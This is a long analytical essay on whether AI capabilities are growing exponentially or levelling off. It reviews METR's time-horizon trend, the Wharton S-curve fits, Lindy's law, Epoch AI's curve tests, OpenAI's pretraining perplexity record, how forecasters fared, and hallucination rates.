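| +4 | 94 | 178 | 1,600 |

The two S-curves differ by only 11% two doubling times before the first inflection point. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect that difference. For example, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 hours to more than 60 hours.

Detecting a slowdown that has already begun is easier than predicting one. The sign to look for is a lengthening doubling time, because the growth rate of a logistic curve is r × (1 − h/K), where r is the initial growth rate, h is performance and K is the ceiling. If performance doubles every four months at first, the doubling time implied by its current growth rate rises to 5.3 months at a quarter of the ceiling and eight months at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling.

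### METR's time-horizon trend

METR estimates each agent's 50% time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A logistic curve is much safer for this than for forecasting progress, because a probability has a known maximum of 1.

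METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's later estimates for some of the best-known models. The last column gives the doubling time that each step implies.

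| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The doubling times are rough, but they don't lengthen as they would on a logistic curve nearing its ceiling.

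The estimates have become less certain as models have improved. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but people had been timed on only five of its 31 long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months.

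Critics question what the trend measures. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most real work. For instance, a computer can score all of them, and none involves working with other people or agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

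Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so they probably improved less in those 21 months than their horizons suggest, and the speed-up since then may be larger than it looks.

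### The Wharton paper

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a single logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve fitted closely, with an inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve in its original paper, but the inflection point was far in the future. METR warns in its explanation of its methods that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, as the gap between these two results illustrates.

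The Wharton curve's inflection point, in June 2025, gives a rough estimate of its ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling there. The curve was lower in June than in August, when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5's measured horizon in that version of the data was 2 hours 17 minutes. Even allowing for the largest error consistent with the overall fit, the ceiling can't have been much above five hours.

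Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model. It separates a language model's base ability, which comes largely from pretraining on text, from the extra ability it gains as a reasoning model, meaning one that its developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before answering:

horizon = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

B is base ability and R is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason in this way. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiplied the two parts because reasoning is useless without a strong base model but makes a strong one much better. They fitted a separate S-curve to each part, with inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing.

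They supported the idea with a theorem about k S-curves multiplied together, each starting later than the one before:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × ... × σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x is time and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between inflection points. At first every component is growing exponentially, so f grows like e^(kx). Once the first few have flattened, f is roughly

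exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and it continues to grow until the last component flattens. Someone who looked only at the total could mistake a series of separate technologies, each with a limit, for one exponential trend.

The growth isn't quite exponential, though. As each component flattens, the growth rate falls from k to k − 1 and eventually to zero. With three components, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to six months after the first flattened and to twelve after the second. METR's doubling times shortened after 2024, which doesn't fit this simple version. The two-part model can fit the shorter times because its components may grow at different speeds and reasoning contributes nothing before 2024.

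### What the error figures mean

Ge and colleagues measured each curve's fit by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons. The square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fitting procedure tried to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Horizons |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Success and failure on each task |
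| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Logarithms of horizons |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes | Success and failure on each task |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Success and failure on each task |

The single S-curve seems to fit best by a wide margin, but the comparison favours it because Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable parameters can usually get closer to known points without predicting new ones any better. METR's exponential has two parameters, the single S-curve has three and the two-part model with S-curves has six.

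The errors are also measured in raw time, so the latest models determine almost all of the score. Suppose a curve gives an early model a horizon of 2 minutes when the true figure is 2 seconds. The estimate is 60 times too high, but the squared error, in minutes, is only about 4. If the curve misses a later model's 160-minute horizon by 10%, the squared error is 256. A curve can therefore fit most of the history badly and still get an excellent score. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a tenfold error counts equally at any length, so it was bound to look worse on a test in minutes.

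Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were optimised for different things, and say that too few models exist for a proper test on unseen data. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth" rather than to produce a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, but wanted the possibility of a plateau to receive similar attention.

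### Scott Alexander's reply and the later models

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in May 2026 that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but that he saw no reason to expect this to happen just when someone analyses it. He put the Wharton forecast first in a mock hall of fame for premature S-curve forecasts. Another entry was a series of official energy forecasts that, year after year, showed the growth of solar power levelling off, though it continued. The United Nations similarly kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

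These examples don't show how common such mistakes are, because Alexander chose failed forecasts and left out S-curve forecasts that were right, such as those for many epidemics.

METR's later measurements are better evidence against the single S-curve. They use the larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon is about 3 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. Raised in proportion, the curve's ceiling is at most about seven hours. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below that, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16. The Opus result alone wouldn't settle the matter, because the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours, but the Mythos result is much harder to reconcile with the curve.

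METR's original trend also turned out too low. GPT-5 had a horizon of three hours in August 2025. By April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, the horizon would have grown to about 6.6 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 12 hours if it doubled every four.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar surprise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative. Forecasters who expected exponential growth were therefore also wrong, though by less than the single S-curve was.

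Alexander's reply came too early to test the two-part model. Ge and colleagues had calculated that the model's forecast would stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then level off. METR's November update found continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, which is some evidence against a plateau beginning in the summer. A few months of data can't rule out a slower decline in the growth rate.

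The two-part model could also still be defended, because it predicts a plateau only if no major breakthrough occurs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggests that much of the recent improvement came from adding conventional software to language models, such as programs that run and check their code. Someone could treat those additions as a third component with its own S-curve and refit the model to the new data. Ge and colleagues accept that curve fitting can't answer the main question, which is whether another advance as important as reasoning will come.

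### Lindy's law

Alexander recommends that people who don't understand what drives a trend use Lindy's law, the assumption that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026.

To turn this into a probability, Alexander assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last very much longer than the rest. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of lasting at least s more:

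P = T / (T + s)

With T = 7, the chance of lasting another seven years is 7/14, or 50%. The chance of lasting another two is 7/9, so the chance of ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

AI Impacts' survey of 11 technologies found a new plateau about once in every 26 years of progress, which implies only about a 7% chance of one over two years.

The 22% also depends on what "about as long again" means. In the simple formula, seven more years is the median, and the average is infinite because a few trends last so long. If seven years is the average instead, the formula becomes (T / (T + s))², and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

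The starting date matters even more. The table applies the simple formula to other dates people might choose, as of May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the first models in METR's record | 7 | 22% |
| November 2022, ChatGPT | 3.5 | 36% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% |

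Alexander says we should measure a trend's age from its last change of shape. If reasoning models changed the trend in 2024, his rule favours the last row. But Lindy's law gives the chance of any change, so the 54% would include the chance that progress speeds up further.

Critics object that nobody has shown that exponential trends have Pareto lifetimes. Lindy's law fails for anything with a natural lifespan, since a person of 90 is unlikely to live to 180. AI progress may have a similar limit, because it depends on supplies of computing power, data and money that can't keep growing at the same pace forever. The law also assumes that people are observing the trend at a random moment, but they may be paying attention to AI because it has just had an unusual burst of progress.

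Another complaint is that the formula makes ignorance look precise. Its 90% range for how much longer the trend will last runs from about four months to 133 years, which barely narrows the possibilities. Alexander wondered what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. He offered the law only as a default and preferred forecasts based on the causes of progress. By his account, forecasters who study those causes think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. He mainly wanted people who predict a plateau to explain what will cause it, or why they expect it sooner than the default. That demand is reasonable and doesn't depend on the 22% figure.

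### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used that curve to predict the horizons of later models. It then added one more model, refitted the curve and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error for models released in the following six months. This is a much better test than the Wharton paper's, because a curve that is too flexible will usually predict new models badly.

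The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI applied them to four measures:

- its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Progress had sped up on the first three. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted those best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On METR's measure, a straight line means exponential growth, so a steeper one means a shorter doubling time. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. The overall finding held across four ways of preparing the data.

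Progress on WeirdML was steady, with no acceleration or plateau, and a single straight line predicted the scores best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated because developers have trained models less for such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

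None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the study didn't directly compare exponential growth with an S-curve. It did allow for a slowdown, since the second of two lines could have been flatter than the first, but a steeper second line fitted the data better. Epoch AI and the Pennsylvania researchers thus agree that reasoning models drove the recent gains. They disagree about the next few years only because Ge and colleagues assume that reasoning will follow its own S-curve, and data from before its inflection point can't establish where the ceiling is.

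AI may also be changing the trend by helping to develop its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal information, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that METR estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and credited AI-assisted research with most of the increase by October 2026. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the increase. Either explanation would make a curve with a fixed growth rate unreliable.

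### Work that is harder to check

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may be slower in fields where success is a matter of judgement.

METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are too few to fit a curve, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

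Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already very large. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task. An expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster.

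Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend. That is the best evidence here for a slowdown, but it covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would slow the measured growth even if the models were getting better quickly.

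## Has generative AI slowed since ChatGPT?

Generative AI's capabilities have kept growing since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they have grown faster since 2024. Pretraining stalled at OpenAI for almost three years, but other kinds of training kept capabilities rising. It is harder to say how much more reliable the models have become, because few people have measured the same type of failure in the same way for long.

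Researchers and journalists have announced a slowdown at least four times since 2017.

| Date | Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | François Chollet of Google sees diminishing returns in vision and speech | June 2018: OpenAI releases the first GPT model |
| March 2022 | Marcus publishes the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* | November 2022: ChatGPT. March 2023: GPT-4 |
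| November 2024 | News reports say that Orion, OpenAI's next model, has disappointed the company | December 2024 to August 2025: the time horizon of OpenAI's best model grows from 40 minutes to 3 hours |
| August 2025 | Critics call GPT-5 underwhelming and expect only small gains from then on | September 2026: AI reaches 94% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics |

### Two early warnings

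Chollet claimed only that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had "entered diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed, and he gave vision and speech as examples. The ImageNet contest supports his claim, since progress there slowed sharply in 2016 as scores neared the limits of the test.

Progress moved to language. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples.

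In January 2018, Marcus's *Deep Learning* quoted Chollet to support a wider claim, that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The paper listed ten weaknesses, including needing enormous amounts of data and performing poorly on tests that differ slightly from the training examples. These weaknesses were real, but deep learning still led to ChatGPT within five years.

The 2022 essay is easier to test, because Marcus has since explained that it was about the limits of pure scaling. GPT-4, released a year after the essay, was much larger than earlier models and predicted text clearly better than GPT-3.5, so scaling was still producing gains at that point.

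On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) argued that almost all of them remained true of every later model. Some now look wrong. Marcus expected mathematical reasoning to stay unreliable, but in 2026 models solved famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus also predicted that developers would be unable to connect a model's output dependably to other programs, but has since attributed much of the models' progress in programming to the software tools they use. The prediction that models would keep inventing facts has held up.

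### Orion and the cost of larger models

Developers made models larger because of scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources that go into training it. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is the computing power used in training. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and A and α are constants that researchers find by experiment. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the avoidable loss. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, even when the law holds perfectly.

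In November 2024 several news outlets reported that AI developers were getting worse returns than they had hoped. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) describes the reports and the argument that followed. The Information wrote that Orion had fallen short of expectations in OpenAI's internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at other leading companies. Sutskever, who had predicted in 2023 that the existing approach would go very far, now said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Marcus told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Anthropic replied that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "there is no wall".

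Everyone quoted had something at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in larger models, while Sutskever had founded a company with less money and computing power than its rivals. But both sides could be right. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, so a larger model can improve exactly as they predict and still disappoint people who hoped it would be much more useful.

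The best evidence for a slowdown came in 2025. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 that February. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Until GPT-5, each main GPT model had been trained with roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's pretraining used less computation than GPT-4.5's.

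A shortage of chips explains part of this. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for roughly three months. The chips it mainly used in 2025 were about three times as fast, so a training run with a hundred times as much computation would have needed about 800,000 of them for the same length of time. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to answer users' questions and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years means tenfold growth every year, which You considers unrealistic. Even a hundredfold increase every three years requires almost fivefold growth a year.

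The critics were also impatient. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Booth that GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, and that only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. He had also gathered from people at OpenAI and Anthropic that some had expected the next models to write a PhD thesis.

### How reasoning models changed the course

When the Orion reports came out, OpenAI had already released o1-preview, an early reasoning model built with the first version of the method that would drive the next year's progress. To train such a model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out intermediate steps and an answer, usually in many separate attempts. Training then makes the sequences that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model also writes out steps when people use it, which lets it do more computation before answering.

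This eased what had looked like a serious shortage of good training data. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Booth that such data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics. Reinforcement learning produces new practice material in those subjects because the model can attempt a problem thousands of times without anyone writing out more solutions. But the first version beat OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o, on only some benchmarks and lost to it on others, so few people could have known in November 2024 how much the method would achieve.

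GPT-5's release in August 2025 brought the doubts back. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, compared pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it. In his account, larger pretraining runs had stopped yielding much improvement some time after GPT-4, so companies had turned to tuning. He expected tuning to improve products but not to produce more large leaps. More than 4,000 users had petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's.

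Newport was right that the source of improvement had changed, but wrong to conclude that progress had slowed. Tuning models had turned out to matter more than making them bigger. According to figures Lee lists, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 3 hours with GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. GPT-5 probably seemed like a small step because users compared it with the reasoning models OpenAI had released in the months before.

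### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that test Newport's account. They give the log-perplexity of its base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not later training. Log-perplexity is the loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the test. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. e^(−score) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the right token. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, the usual convention. OpenAI tested the models on its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training.

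| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

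Even the slower rate overstates the progress made between 2023 and 2025. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, more than three and a half years' progress at that rate, so very little of the progress came after GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. By this measure, pretraining at OpenAI plateaued.

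The exception was GPT-4.5, which had been widely seen as a disappointment. According to Mowshowitz, it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Making the model larger had therefore improved its predictions, as expected from the scaling laws. The later plateau mostly reflects OpenAI's decision to build smaller models and use its computing power for reasoning. The plateau did not hold back capability much, because training a model to reason greatly increases what it can do even though, as OpenAI points out, it does not lower the model's log-perplexity at all.

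People give different explanations for why the score began to fall so fast in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions to research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying the research saved up over that time to a much larger stock of chips. These explanations are compatible, and both make the acceleration look partly like a one-off.

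The cause matters for forecasts. OpenAI's models would take about five months to go from 0.76 to the middle of the 0.68–0.70 range at the new rate, and about three years at the old rate.

The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of code, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the plateau may look flatter than it was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

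OpenAI does not know the lowest possible score either, because some of the code is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that limit, the score will fall more slowly even if their abilities keep growing. If this curve flattens in the future, it could be another case of a score reaching its limit.

### Test scores and open problems in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

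The index has no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's pretraining record. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December to explain the mismatch. They suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, so a better base model need not raise the index in proportion.

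In November 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index's growth rate had roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three of its four measures. But nostalgebraist noticed that the 2024 speed-up was at first confined to OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress doubled only once.

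METR finds that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because AI now helps with the research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic instead sped up because it got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding but grants that the public models alone could also fit one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The evidence that progress has sped up a second time is therefore weaker than the evidence that it has not slowed.

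Scores on individual tests have risen even more than the index. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. At its release in early 2025, the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable could use tools, unlike the first models tested, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. The test's creators have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in independent testing.

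FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems, up to the level of current research. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The best score can now rise by at most 6 percentage points, so it will flatten even if models keep improving.

High scores can mislead when a model has seen the questions in training. For example, *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *The Yale Review*, notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

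Unsolved problems avoid this objection because nobody has published the answers. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved Navier–Stokes, a problem about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. Formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz cautions that the lower log-perplexity may not have caused the breakthrough, since many other things were improving at the same time.

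Progress has been less even outside mathematics and programming. In November 2025 Marcus shared unpublished results from the researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah. Models' scores on a mathematics test seemed to be growing exponentially, but their scores on a test combining privacy with understanding other people's thoughts were rising more slowly, roughly in a straight line. In METR's recent results, models' performance at designing tests and judging philosophical arguments also lags behind their performance at programming.

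Capability results from the four years since ChatGPT contradict the strong version of the plateau argument. Pretraining plateaued at one company, and the best models neared the maximum score on some tests, but no broad measure of their capability has stayed flat. The evidence is strongest for work that a computer can check. Models have also improved in other fields, but too few people have measured how fast.

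### How forecasters did

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
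|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
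| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such results. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

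Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell if the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores grow. A test score that has doubled from 2% to 4% often doubles again to 8%, rather than rising by another two points to 6%.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several concern closely related things, so they are not independent tests. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anything they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. That assessment is generous to some of them. Marcus noted in 2025 that Musk, for example, had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of that year.

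Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania finds it puzzling that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, yet the economic upheaval many of them also predicted has not come.

Revenue is evidence that does not depend on benchmarks. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argued in May that customers who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about its value, so the burden of proof is now on anyone who expects a sharp slowdown. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter, replied that a trend can't be used to predict anything unless someone explains what drives it, and that useful but narrow products could have earned the same money. Bouchard is right that revenue cannot show how general the models' abilities are, but it is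 evidence against Marcus's 2025 remark that companies saw little benefit from newer models.

### Do models still guess when they don't know?

Hallucinations, or invented facts, are the failure that critics mention most. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures one cause, which is guessing. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and allows a model to say that it doesn't know. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of saying it didn't know. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

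If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate g, then

share of all answers that are false = (1 − a) × g

The table gives the rates that Artificial Analysis reported in October and November 2026. The last column shows a made-up case in which every model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions if the model knows 60 |
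|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

The gap between 59% and 4% is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that such failures are inherent in language models, at least if that means their frequency is fixed. Developers can evidently train a model to guess much less. But a cautious model may also decline questions it would have answered correctly, and each such refusal lowers its hallucination rate.

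These figures cover a single autumn, so they are too limited to show whether guessing is becoming rarer across the industry. Under the formula, false answers can become less common even at a constant hallucination rate, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. Tencent reported that its newest translation model leaves out or invents content 74% less often than its predecessor, but the trend for factual questions in general is unknown.

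Models could keep making the same kinds of mistakes even if each kind had become a hundred times rarer, so Marcus's observation that hundreds of models have had "always the same failure modes" doesn't show whether generative AI has slowed.

### Uneven skill

Mitchell writes about the unevenness of the models' abilities, or "jagged intelligence". A person who can solve one problem can usually solve a similar one, but a language model may succeed at the first and fail at the second. Mitchell cites tests by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

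Marcus's 2018 paper describes an earlier example of this weakness. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages that neural networks had to answer questions about, and average accuracy across 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Systems eight years and many generations apart therefore failed in a similar way. But the Apple researchers used different questions, so the two experiments don't show how much the weakness has shrunk.

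Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents, in tests that included models from mid-2026, still did worse when instructions were reworded. To learn whether unevenness is declining, testers would need to give the same altered problems to each generation of models and compare the drops in accuracy. Mitchell gives no such comparison, and the rate of any decline is unknown.

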